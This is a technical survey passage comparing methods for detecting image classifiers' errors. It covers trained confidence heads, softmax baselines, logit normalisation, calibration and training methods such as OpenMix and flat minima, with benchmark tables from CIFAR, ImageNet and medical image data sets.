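On CAMELYON, ConfidNet halved the AURC from 10.1 to 5.04 and raised AUROC from 89.2% to 95.6%. Both scores came from classifiers with the same accuracy, so the gain comes from better ranking. It is much larger than the gain Corbière and colleagues had reported on photographs. Deep Gamblers had an even better AURC of 4.08, but its classifier was 96.3% accurate instead of 94.0%, so part of its advantage comes from making fewer errors.

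Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested consistently beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Trained detectors did win on some data sets, in one case by a wide margin, but someone choosing a detector for a new task couldn't have known in advance whether to expect the CAMELYON result or the iWildCam one.

The baseline in this conclusion is also stronger than the name suggests, because Jaeger and colleagues count dropout averaging as a softmax baseline. Averaging 50 passes takes far more computation at test time than running ConfidNet. ConfidNet beat the ordinary softmax score on three of the six data sets, or on four if the CIFAR-100 comparison uses the softmax score of ConfidNet's own network. Its win on SVHN and its loss on BREEDS were both negligible. It beat dropout averaging only on CAMELYON.

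A method can also do badly in a benchmark because it was poorly implemented. Jaeger and colleagues checked for this by comparing their versions with the published results. At 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, their Deep Gamblers network had a selective error of 1.37%, compared with 2.19% in the original paper, mainly because their classifier was more accurate. Their version of the confidence branch matched or beat the original on most tests of novel inputs. Poor implementation therefore probably doesn't explain the weak results.

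The choice of classifier often mattered more than the choice of detector. Jaeger and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of network, which had been pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. On CIFAR-100, this cut the AURC of the softmax score from 70.2 to 14.2. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 91.6%, while AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 90.3%, so most of the gain came from the classifier making fewer errors. iWildCam was again the exception. There, the transformer was less accurate than the convolutional network, and its AURC was 86.1.

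### Results under covariate shift

To test covariate shift, FD-Shifts uses images from new sources and new varieties of the known classes. Jaeger and colleagues also corrupted the CIFAR test images in 15 ways, including noise and blur, at five intensity levels. The table again gives AURC times 1,000.

| Test | Softmax score | Dropout-averaged softmax | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 |
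| BREEDS, new varieties | 175 | 173 | 176 |
| CAMELYON, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100 in broad groups, new varieties | 230 | 217 | 232 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |

ConfidNet still beat the ordinary softmax score on CAMELYON and CIFAR-10. On CAMELYON scans from another hospital, however, its lead in AUROC shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4, with ConfidNet at 73.6% and softmax at 71.2%. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 94.0% to 73.9%, and both scores became much worse at finding its errors.

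Deep Gamblers' abstention output had the best AURC on familiar CAMELYON scans, but on scans from another hospital its AURC was 218, far worse than the softmax score's. It did even worse on new varieties in the corresponding CIFAR-100 test, with an AURC of 376. Its classifier was only 42.0% accurate there, compared with 56.5% for the network behind the softmax score, so much of its poor AURC came from the classifier's additional errors. The confidence branch also did worse than the softmax score on both tests, with AURCs of 282 and 241.

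A hospital that tests a trained detector only on its own scans could misjudge how well the detector will work elsewhere.

### Results on new classes

Jaeger and colleagues also mixed familiar test images with novel ones. They left out the familiar images the classifier got wrong, so the results measure how well a score separates novel inputs from correct predictions.

The differences in AURC look small in these tests because most of the test inputs are novel. When Jaeger and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 classifier images of house numbers, about three quarters of the inputs were novel, so even a perfect ordering would have an AURC of about 409. The softmax score had an AURC of 429 and the confidence branch 420, so the branch removed nearly half of the avoidable excess. Its AUROC was 97.8%, compared with 95.8% for the softmax score. These results agree with the gains DeVries and Taylor reported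 for novel inputs.

But the gain did not carry over to CIFAR-100. With house numbers as the novel inputs again, the branch had a worse AURC than the softmax score, 617 against 533. ConfidNet also did worse than the softmax score on this test, at 552. It did clearly better than the softmax score, 285 against 321, when the novel inputs came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Deep Gamblers beat the softmax score on both tests, with 520 and 291, but lost to it when the novel inputs were CIFAR-10 pictures, which are more similar to those in CIFAR-100.

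Scores designed for novel inputs were just as specialised. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's hidden features lie from those of the training classes. With the vision transformer, it beat the softmax score at separating familiar house-number digits from digits left out of training (an AURC of 124 against 147). It did worse than the softmax score at finding errors on familiar iWildCam pictures (188 against 86.1).

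### Discarding the trained selector

Researchers can avoid the confound by comparing a trained selector with the softmax score of the same network. Huang and colleagues did not make this comparison for Self-Adaptive Training.

In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained a network to abstain, then discarded the part that decides when to abstain and used the softmax score instead. According to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026), Feng's team did this with methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, and the softmax score did better than the selectors it replaced. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) describes Feng's result the same way, for some of the best methods of this kind.

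If the softmax score selects better than the trained selector on the same network, the selector can't explain these methods' success. The training must have improved the classifier or its softmax output.

The FD-Shifts results for Deep Gamblers support the same conclusion. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the method's unusual loss might help the classifier itself, so they also tested the dropout-averaged softmax score of networks trained with it.

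| Data set | Ordinary network, averaged softmax | Deep Gamblers network, averaged softmax | Deep Gamblers network, abstention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 52.6 | 54.8 | 101 |
| BREEDS | 7.79 | 7.05 | 11.0 |
| CAMELYON | 6.93 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.29 | 5.39 |
| SVHN | 4.75 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

On five of the six data sets, the averaged softmax score beat Deep Gamblers' abstention output. The exception was CAMELYON, where the two were close and both were well ahead of the ordinary network. Most of Deep Gamblers' advantage on CAMELYON therefore seems to come from its training rather than the abstention output.

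This test is less strict than Feng and colleagues', because only the softmax score, not the abstention output, benefited from averaging over 50 passes. Jaeger and colleagues also chose the payoff *o* separately for each score, so the last two columns often come from different networks. But averaging is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on iWildCam, where it lowered the AURC of ordinary networks only from 62.3 to 52.6.

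### SYNC loss and the case for keeping the selector

Mishra and colleagues think the trained selector is worth keeping but SelectiveNet trains it badly. The selection head learns from each training example's loss, which is low for almost every image once the network fits its training data. In their examples, SelectiveNet's head accepted wrong predictions with low softmax scores or rejected correct ones with high softmax scores.

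Their remedy, SYNC loss, adds a penalty to SelectiveNet's loss whenever the selection head disagrees with the softmax score:

$$L = L_{\text{SelectiveNet}} + \mu\,\bigl(g(x) - p_{\max}(x)^{\gamma}\bigr)^2$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the output of the selection head, *p*ₘₐₓ(*x*) is the softmax score and *μ* sets the weight of the penalty. If the head gives a photograph 0.95 and the softmax score is 0.55, the penalty is 0.16*μ* when *γ* is 1. The exponent *γ* changes the spacing of the targets but not their order. With *γ* = 2, softmax scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become targets of 0.81 and 0.36.

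Mishra and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They report that it beats earlier methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. A learned selector may therefore do better than Feng and colleagues' result suggests.

The design makes it hard to tell whether the selector is responsible for an improvement, though. A head that copied the softmax score would rank predictions in the same order and gain nothing over it. If the head does better than its own network's softmax score, the gain must come from the rest of the loss, which still trains it to reject examples with a high training loss. But the penalty also changes the classifier, since training can reduce the disagreement by moving either the head or the softmax score. Mishra and colleagues count the resulting improvement in the classifier as a benefit of the method. That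 improvement alone could explain a lower selective error than SelectiveNet's. Separating the two effects would require comparing the SYNC head with the softmax score of the same SYNC-trained network.

They also argue for keeping the selector because softmax scores tend to be overconfident, so a system relying on them accepts predictions it should reject. But a user can correct for that by raising the threshold.

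### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, handled the confound differently from Jaeger and colleagues. Because risk-coverage measures also reward the classifier's accuracy, they used AUROC and kept the classifier the same wherever they could.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six medical data sets. Three contain tiny images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs, and the others contain chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. Bernhardt's team trained every network with dropout, including those used for the softmax score, because dropout itself can affect how well a network ranks its errors. Other researchers had compared dropout methods with softmax scores from networks trained without dropout.

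None of the other eight scores consistently beat the softmax score. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on every data set but were not reliably better at ranking their own errors. TrustScore compares an image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. It did well on some data sets but badly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's hidden features separated the classes less clearly.

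The softmax score had an AUROC above 75% on every data set, but at a threshold that flagged 20% of the correct predictions, it too missed a very large share of the errors on most data sets.

Although the benchmark compared nine scores, it provides limited evidence about trained detectors. Only ConfidNet had a trained confidence head, and Bernhardt and colleagues left out the second stage of its training, which had produced more than half of its AUPR gain on CIFAR-100. They also repeated the benchmark with two other network designs but omitted ConfidNet because of the resources it required.

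Some of the tests were also small. The ultrasound collection has only 780 scans, and 156 of them (20%) were used for testing. A classifier that is 74% accurate makes about 40 errors on that many scans, so a modest difference between two scores could easily be due to chance. The retina test set, with 42,670 photographs, is much more informative.

### Twenty-two scores across two types of network

The November 2025 benchmark *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores on four sets of small photographs. Claudio Claros-Olivares and Austin Brockmeier trained convolutional networks with the methods behind ConfidNet, the confidence branch and Deep Gamblers, and computed the other scores on the same networks. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer. Each learned output is compared with the softmax score of its own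 network, as in the test by Feng and colleagues.

The researchers ranked the scores in each test, then used statistical tests to find the group that could not be distinguished from the best. For detecting errors on familiar images, this group often included the softmax score and GEN, another score computed from the class probabilities, on both types of network. The learned confidence outputs also appeared in the top group on the convolutional networks.

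This verdict on trained detectors is milder than the one Feng and colleagues reached. The learned outputs sometimes matched the softmax score, though the authors don't single them out as better. Being left out of a top group is also only weak evidence against a score, because the authors' correction for the large number of comparisons could add scores to the top groups in their main results but not remove any.

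On novel inputs, the best score depended on the type of network and how unfamiliar the images were. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the new data sets into near, middle and far groups, using distances computed by a separate image model. On convolutional networks, scores based on the size of the logits did best on near inputs, and scores that compare an image's features with the learned classes became stronger as the inputs grew less familiar. On the transformer, most of the leading scores measured how poorly a simplified description of the training features fit the new image.

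They then tried to predict which scores would work on a new network. Their predictor uses eight measurements of how tightly the training images of each class cluster in the last hidden layer. They fitted it on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another, ResNet-18, where it recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each network. They report that its recommendations reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the best fixed score.

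That comparison overstates the shortlist's benefit because it measures the shortfall of the shortlist's best member, which a user would still have to identify. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, a fairer standard, the reduction in shortfall was about 36% for near and middle inputs and 65% for far ones. The predictions were no better than a random shortlist on vision transformers and a collection of ImageNet models. They also cover only novel inputs, so they give little help in choosing a detector of ordinary errors.

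### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the evidence on trained detectors comes from modest convolutional networks. FD-Shifts includes a vision transformer, but Jaeger and colleagues tested none of the three trained detectors on it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used small photographs. They list several newer training methods that they did not cover, including full fine-tuning of networks pretrained on unlabelled images.

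Trained detectors might do better or worse on stronger classifiers. Richer hidden features might reveal more about which predictions are wrong, but a stronger classifier makes fewer errors for a detector to learn from. The transformer in FD-Shifts got 98.8% of the familiar CIFAR-10 test images right, which leaves about 110 errors among 9,000.

The benchmarks also gave detectors few labelled errors to learn from. FD-Shifts sets aside 1,000 images per data set for tuning, and on CIFAR-10 these include fewer than 60 that the convolutional network misclassifies. Beyond these, ConfidNet has only the few errors the classifier makes on its own training data. A hospital whose radiologists checked its classifier's predictions for several years could collect thousands of errors on new scans. None of these comparisons shows how a detector trained on such a collection would do against the softmax score.

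## Can better use of the classifier's outputs improve the score?

The softmax score is only one way to turn a classifier's logits into a confidence score. On some networks, computing it more carefully or using a formula with one adjustable number raises AUROC by about ten points, without retraining the classifier or training a detector. A trained detector that beats a badly computed softmax score can therefore still do worse than a well computed one.

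### Scores that round to 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a softmax score very close to 1 can round to exactly 1. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and with two classes the rounding happens when the winning logit leads by about 17. The lead needed is about 8 in 16-bit format and about 37 in 64-bit format. If the ape-and-bear classifier gives "ape" a lead of 18 on one photograph and 25 on another, both get a 32-bit score of 1, and no threshold can separate them.

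Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space, which made the softmax score much worse at finding errors. Going back to 32 bits did not fully solve it. The table shows the results for their vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

| Precision | Scores rounded to 1 | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.30% | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.85% | 3.48 |
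| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.90% | 0.95 |

The predictions are the same in all three rows, so the whole difference comes from arithmetic. Moving from 32 to 64 bits added nine points of AUROC, more than the 6.4 points ConfidNet gained on the CAMELYON tissue scans.

Computing the baseline at low precision can also reverse a comparison. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores designed for novel inputs, had an AURC of 1.48 on the same data set with a vision transformer. This was less than half the AURC of the softmax score computed in 32-bit precision, but clearly worse than the AURC of the same score in 64-bit. Researchers who used the default 32-bit precision would have concluded that the Mahalanobis distance finds errors better than the softmax score.

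The convolutional networks in FD-Shifts give less extreme scores, and rounding hardly affected them. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 93.7% at both 32 and 64 bits. Jaeger and colleagues used 64 bits for their main results, so rounding doesn't explain why the softmax score did well there. Rounding mainly affects comparisons on very accurate, very confident networks.

They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying the softmax function, or first dividing them by a constant to make the scores less extreme. One can also avoid the rounding by rearranging the formula. If *z*ₘₐₓ is the winning logit, the softmax score equals

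$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \ne \max} e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)}$$

A smaller *S* means a higher softmax score, so ranking by either gives the same order. The 32-bit format represents very small numbers much more precisely than numbers very close to 1. For the leads of 18 and 25, *S* is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which are easy to tell apart.

### When rescaling changes the order

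A rescaling that keeps the order of the scores, such as squaring them, cannot improve a detector. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse because they create ties. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few intervals and replaces each score with the accuracy in its interval. Suppose it puts the ten photographs from the first section into two bins, one for scores below 0.80 and one for the rest. The upper bin contains seven predictions, six of them right, and the lower bin contains three, two of them right. The new scores are 0.86 and 0.67, which are perfectly calibrated on this set. But AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.63, because the error at 0.90 now ties with six correct predictions. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason.

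Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, divides every logit by the same number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and one above 1 makes them more even. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of the inputs' scores, though researchers often assume it can't because it never changes which class has the highest probability. With two classes, the order stays the same because the score depends only on the gap between the two logits.

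| Logits | Softmax score at *T* = 1 | Softmax score at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, −10 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The first prediction has one close rival class, and the second has two that are further behind. At *T* = 1, the two distant rivals together have slightly more probability than the close one. Lowering the temperature shrinks the probabilities of distant rivals faster than those of close ones, so the second prediction ends up with higher confidence than the first.

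Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example, but they argue that such swaps need finely tuned logits and affect only a vanishingly small share of inputs. Their argument is about the temperature at which two scores are exactly equal, which is 0.87 in the example. But a swap doesn't require that exact value, because the second prediction ranks higher at every temperature below 0.87 and lower at every temperature above it. Two predictions swap whenever the temperature that makes their scores equal lies between 1 and the chosen temperature. This may be common in a task with hundreds of classes.

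Measurements on real networks suggest that better use of a classifier's outputs sometimes improves the score. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Luís Felipe Cattelan and Danilo Silva tuned the temperature of the image classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL to minimize AURC. This raised the AUROC for detecting its errors from 77.3% to 86.1%.

### Logit *p*-normalisation

Cattelan and Silva got a slightly better result with a score that skips the softmax function. They call it MaxLogit-pNorm. It first subtracts the average logit, *z̄*, from every logit, then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

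$$g(x) = \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K}|z_j-\bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The denominator is called the *p*-norm. Hundreds of modest logits can make up most of the sum when *p* is small, but the few largest logits make up almost all of it when *p* is larger. The user tries several values of *p*, such as the whole numbers up to 10, and keeps the one with the lowest AURC on labelled examples held out from training.

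Two hypothetical photographs in a task with 1,000 classes illustrate what *p* does. The winning logit is 8 for both. On photograph A, one rival has a logit of 7 and the other 998 classes have 0. On photograph B, the strongest rival has a logit of 2, another 499 classes have 1.5, and the remaining 499 have −1.5. Each photograph's average logit is so close to zero that subtracting it makes almost no difference.

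| Score | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Softmax score at *T* = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| *p*-normalised, *p* = 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| *p*-normalised, *p* = 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The softmax score is higher for A because the many weak rivals on B together take more probability than the single strong rival on A. If the classifier gives unlikely classes too much probability, those weak rivals are little evidence of whether its prediction is right, and B should have the higher score. Both *p* = 5 and a low temperature rank B above A, while *p* = 2 gives the weak rivals even more weight than the softmax score does.

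Real logits can look like this. In EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of EfficientNet-V2-XL, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice the runner-up's weight in the softmax calculation. Tuning *p* reduced their combined weight to about 2% of the runner-up's.

Softmax scores at temperature *T* rank predictions in the same order as *p*-normalisation of the exponentiated logits with *p* = 1/*T*. This explains why Cattelan and Silva found that the two methods tend to help the same networks. They think normalising the logits themselves works better because most centred logits are close to zero and add almost nothing to the sum, whereas a softmax temperature low enough to remove them can also suppress competing classes that matter.

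The largest logit needs the division to beat the softmax score. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, its AUROC was 63.5% without the division and 87.4% with it, compared with 77.3% for the softmax score.

### Which classifiers gained

Cattelan and Silva tested the method on 84 classifiers that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran each experiment on ten random splits, each with 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They measured ranking with the first section's rescaled AURC, which is 0 for perfect ordering and 1 for random ordering. The table shows a few of the results.

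| Classifier | Accuracy | Softmax score | Temperature tuned for calibration | Temperature tuned for AURC | *p*-normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| WideResNet-50 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 0.301 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.202 |
| ViT-L/16, larger images | 87.1% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.151 |

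Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained noticeably. EfficientNet-V2-XL gained the most. It is one of the more accurate classifiers in the test, but its softmax score was so poor that no threshold could bring the selective error below about 5%. At low coverage, the error rose as the system became stricter, so some of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. With normalised logits, the same network reached a 2% error while accepting 55% of the images.

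Normalisation made the ranking slightly worse for some classifiers, including old, weak networks such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, but also the vision transformer ViT-L/16, one of the most accurate in the collection. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend comparing the two scores on the held-out images and keeping the softmax score unless the new one is better. The average gain they report across all 84 classifiers, 0.069 on the rescaled AURC, counts every loss or negligible gain as zero, so it assumes that the user makes this choice correctly.

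The method mostly improved poor confidence scores and did not surpass good ones. After tuning, EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.169, still worse than the 0.147 that ViT-L/16 reached with its ordinary softmax score. Tuning also made AURC follow accuracy almost perfectly across the 84 classifiers, so the more accurate classifier was nearly always the better choice. Before tuning, a user sometimes had to choose between a more accurate classifier and one with a better confidence score.

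Tuning a single number takes little data. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough for nearly the full gain on ImageNet, and fewer than 100 on CIFAR-100. Fixing *p* at 5 for every classifier gave 99% of the average gain from tuning, although 5 looks like the best value only in hindsight. A trained head has far more parameters to fit, and ConfidNet often did worse when trained on held-out data alone.

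Cattelan and Silva compared only scores computed from the logits, so their results don't show whether a detector that uses hidden features would improve on a tuned score. They do show that the plain softmax score can be a weak baseline. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing a better temperature raises the AUROC by slightly more than eight points, so a detector that beat the plain softmax score by eight points would still do slightly worse than the tuned score.

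### Results on shifted images

A value of *p* tuned on clean images could fail on other images. Cattelan and Silva therefore tested the tuned scores, unchanged, on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet, and on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption. The gains on ImageNetV2 were similar to those on the original images.

They also measured how many predictions a system has to reject to restore its original accuracy. A ResNet-50 classifier was 80.8% accurate on clean images.

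| Test images | Accuracy without rejection | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy, softmax score | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy, *p*-normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, second of five corruption levels | 58.9% | 52.3% | 58.6% |

Normalisation let the system accept about six more predictions in every hundred on the corrupted images at the same accuracy. The gain on ImageNetV2 was about two and a half in every hundred.

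All the classifiers ranked their predictions worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, even with tuned scores. But they were also less accurate on ImageNetV2, and the decline in ranking was about what one would expect from the loss of accuracy. These tests cover only familiar classes, so they don't show how well the method detects novel inputs.

### Measures that use all the class probabilities

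The softmax score directly uses only the largest probability, while two common alternatives, entropy and the Gini index, use all of them. Entropy is lowest when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The Gini index, one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, behaves similarly. Without tuning, neither gave a noticeable gain over the softmax score on any of the 84 ImageNet classifiers. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, entropy did much worse, with an AUROC of 68.9%. Like the softmax score, entropy is sensitive to small probabilities spread over many unlikely classes.

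Cattelan and Silva also tested formulas with more adjustable numbers. One combines the largest and second-largest probabilities with separate weights, and another gives each input its own temperature based on its entropy. Tuned for AURC, these gave average gains of 0.039 and 0.063 respectively. Neither did better than normalised logits, which have one adjustable number and gained 0.069. A single tuned temperature gained 0.058.

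None of these measures depends on which classes share the probability. Suppose a classifier often confuses apes with monkeys but rarely with bears. A prediction with 0.8 for "ape" and 0.2 for "monkey" is then more likely to be wrong than one with 0.8 for "ape" and 0.2 for "bear", but the softmax score, entropy and Gini index are the same for both.

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) address this in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*. Their measure gives every pair of classes a weight *d*ᵢⱼ, learned from predictions that the classifier got right and wrong:

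$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

If every pair of different classes has a weight of 1, the uncertainty is the Gini index. If the weight is 1 for ape and monkey but 0.2 for ape and bear, the first prediction gets an uncertainty of 0.32 and the second 0.064, so the system flags the first one sooner. Dadalto and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods on several image classification tasks.

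This is a small trained detector, and it needs labelled errors like any other. A few hundred errors might cover the 45 possible pairs of ten classes, but a thousand classes have almost 500,000 pairs, most of which would never occur among the errors in a held-out set of ordinary size.

### Does calibration help or harm error detection?

Reports conflict on whether calibration helps. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and, according to Cattelan and Silva, found that temperature scaling improved selective classification for some and worsened it for others. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) warn in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that calibration can make errors harder to detect.

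Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. It made the softmax scores much better calibrated on all three networks but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Self-Adaptive Training reduced excess AURC slightly, and ensembles of five networks reduced it most. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a method has to reorder predictions to find more errors, and that temperature scaling reorders them too little to matter.

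Their result doesn't rule out the larger gains on ImageNet, because they used temperature scaling as a calibration method, which normally means choosing the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, a temperature chosen this way achieved only about 37% of the improvement in rescaled AURC that came from tuning the temperature for AURC itself.

Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that gained most from tuning were underconfident, with scores lower than their accuracy justified. They had expected overconfidence to be the cause of poor ranking, but networks that gave many predictions a score above 0.999 tended to rank them well.

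That helps explain the conflicting reports. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1 to become calibrated, and temperatures below 1 were usually best for ranking too, so calibration moves the temperature in the right direction. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which gives the less likely classes more influence on the score. The harm was small in the ImageNet results. Temperature scaling for calibration worsened the rescaled AURC from 0.184 to 0.185 for VGG-16 and from 0.191 to 0.194 for DenseNet-161, both older networks.

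Better calibration also did not always mean better ranking across the whole collection. The average calibration error was 13.1% for the plain softmax score and 3.0% with a temperature tuned for calibration. A temperature tuned for AURC found errors better, but its average calibration error was 10.4%.

Methods that affect calibration during training are more of a concern, because they change what the network learns to output. Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, both make errors harder to detect. Xia and colleagues later found the same for label smoothing. Label smoothing and mixup are common in modern training recipes, and both teach the network to spread some probability over other classes. Cattelan and Silva suspect that these methods caused the underconfidence in their 58 improvable classifiers, but they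 did not test this by retraining any network without them.

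## Do extra training or extra computation help to find errors?

Label smoothing and mixup make errors harder to find, but other training methods aim to make them easier to find. These methods still use the softmax score, so they don't need a separate head to predict correctness. Researchers have also tried running the classifier several times on each image, or giving it extra information, such as written descriptions of the classes or sound alongside video.

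Of these, only the sound adds information about the case itself, so only the sound could raise the ceiling on a detector's performance.

### Training on blends with unrelated images

Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated images, is very good at detecting novel inputs. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested in *OpenMix* whether it also helps to find errors. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 300,000 random photographs from outside the CIFAR classes as the unrelated images.

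On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure lowered the AUROC for errors by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell by 1.7 points on one network and hardly changed on the other two. Even where AUROC hardly changed, the most confident errors became harder to detect. On a wide residual network, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 39% of the errors, up from 30%.

Zhu and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure lowers the network's confidence in its correct predictions, which brings the scores of correct predictions and errors closer together. They compare this effect to label smoothing. The unrelated photographs used for Outlier Exposure also differ too much from the images the classifier gets wrong, which are ordinary pictures of familiar classes.

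Their own method, OpenMix, changes both the labels and the images. It adds one class to the classifier, a reject class for unrelated images. It then blends each training image *x* with an unrelated image *x̃*, pixel by pixel, and divides the label in the same proportion:

$$\text{image} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\tilde{x}, \qquad \text{label} = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{reject}}$$

Each blend uses a randomly drawn proportion *λ*. If the image is 70% ape and 30% street scene, the network should give "ape" a probability of 0.7 and the reject class 0.3. The network trains on both the blends and the ordinary images, which keep their original labels. After training, the system ignores the reject class and uses the largest probability among the original classes as its confidence score.

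Ordinary training uses only images labeled 100% as one class, so the network gets little training in assigning lower confidence to images that lie between the classes, where many errors occur. The blends are meant to fill this gap. Unlike Outlier Exposure, the method doesn't train the network to spread probability over the wrong original classes, because the rest of the label always goes to the reject class.

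With a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, combining the reject class with blending raised AUROC from 90.1% to 92.1%. The reject class alone raised it to 91.2% but slightly lowered accuracy. Blending alone, with the rest of the label spread evenly over the original classes, lowered AUROC to 87.1%. Using random noise as the unrelated images also gave a noticeable improvement, though real images worked better.

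The gain was larger on damaged images. At the highest of five corruption levels, average AUROC over 15 kinds of corruption rose from 73.3% to 80.4%.

OpenMix also beat the published results of ConfidNet, the head that predicts the true-class probability, on a VGG-16 network. On CIFAR-100, OpenMix's AURC was 0.073 against ConfidNet's 0.108, but their AUROCs were almost the same, at 87.5% and 87.2%. The AURC and excess AURC values imply that OpenMix's classifier was about 74% accurate and ConfidNet's about 67%, so most of the advantage in AURC came from making fewer errors.

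### Why flat minima might separate errors better

Training adjusts a network's weights until the loss on the training data is low. A small change in the weights raises the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but only slightly at a flat one. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and two colleagues (2024), who also developed OpenMix, argue that a classifier at a flat minimum should be better at ranking its own errors.

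Zhu and colleagues argue that a flat minimum should give most correct predictions a comfortable lead. If "ape" leads "bear" by only a little, a small change in the weights can reverse the prediction and raise the loss, which seldom happens at a flat minimum. This doesn't explain why errors should have low scores, because a wrong prediction with a large lead is just as hard to reverse. To explain that, they rely on earlier findings that flat minima make networks less dependent on misleading features, such as a background that usually goes with one class. They also use a mathematical bound in which a flatter solution has a smaller gap between training and test loss, and infer that the classifier's probabilities should then be closer to the true ones. The bound doesn't guarantee a better ranking, so the support for their argument comes mainly from experiments.

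They also noticed that the AUROC for errors can fall late in training while accuracy is still rising. This gave them another reason to try flat minima, which had reduced a similar kind of overfitting in other work.

They combined two existing methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, first moves the weights *θ* a short distance *ρ* in the direction that raises the loss *L* fastest:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta)\rVert}$$

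SAM then computes the gradient at *θ* + *ε* and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low for nearby weights. The other method, stochastic weight averaging, averages the network's weights from the later part of training. The result is a single network, so prediction takes no more computation than before. Training takes more, because SAM computes two gradients for each update. OpenMix also adds computation, since it processes a batch of blends with every ordinary batch.

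### How much of the gain comes from accuracy?

Both methods change the classifier's predictions, so their gains may come from both better accuracy and better ranking. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so it can separate the two effects. The last column below shows how much of the improvement would remain if accuracy rose as reported but AUROC stayed the same. "Flat minima" means SAM and weight averaging together. All rows use the softmax score.

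| Data set and network | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Fall in AUGRC | Part due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Ordinary | 94.3% | 90.1% | | |
| | OpenMix | 95.0% | 92.1% | 27% | 51% |
| | Flat minima | 94.4% | 94.1% | 32% | 4% |
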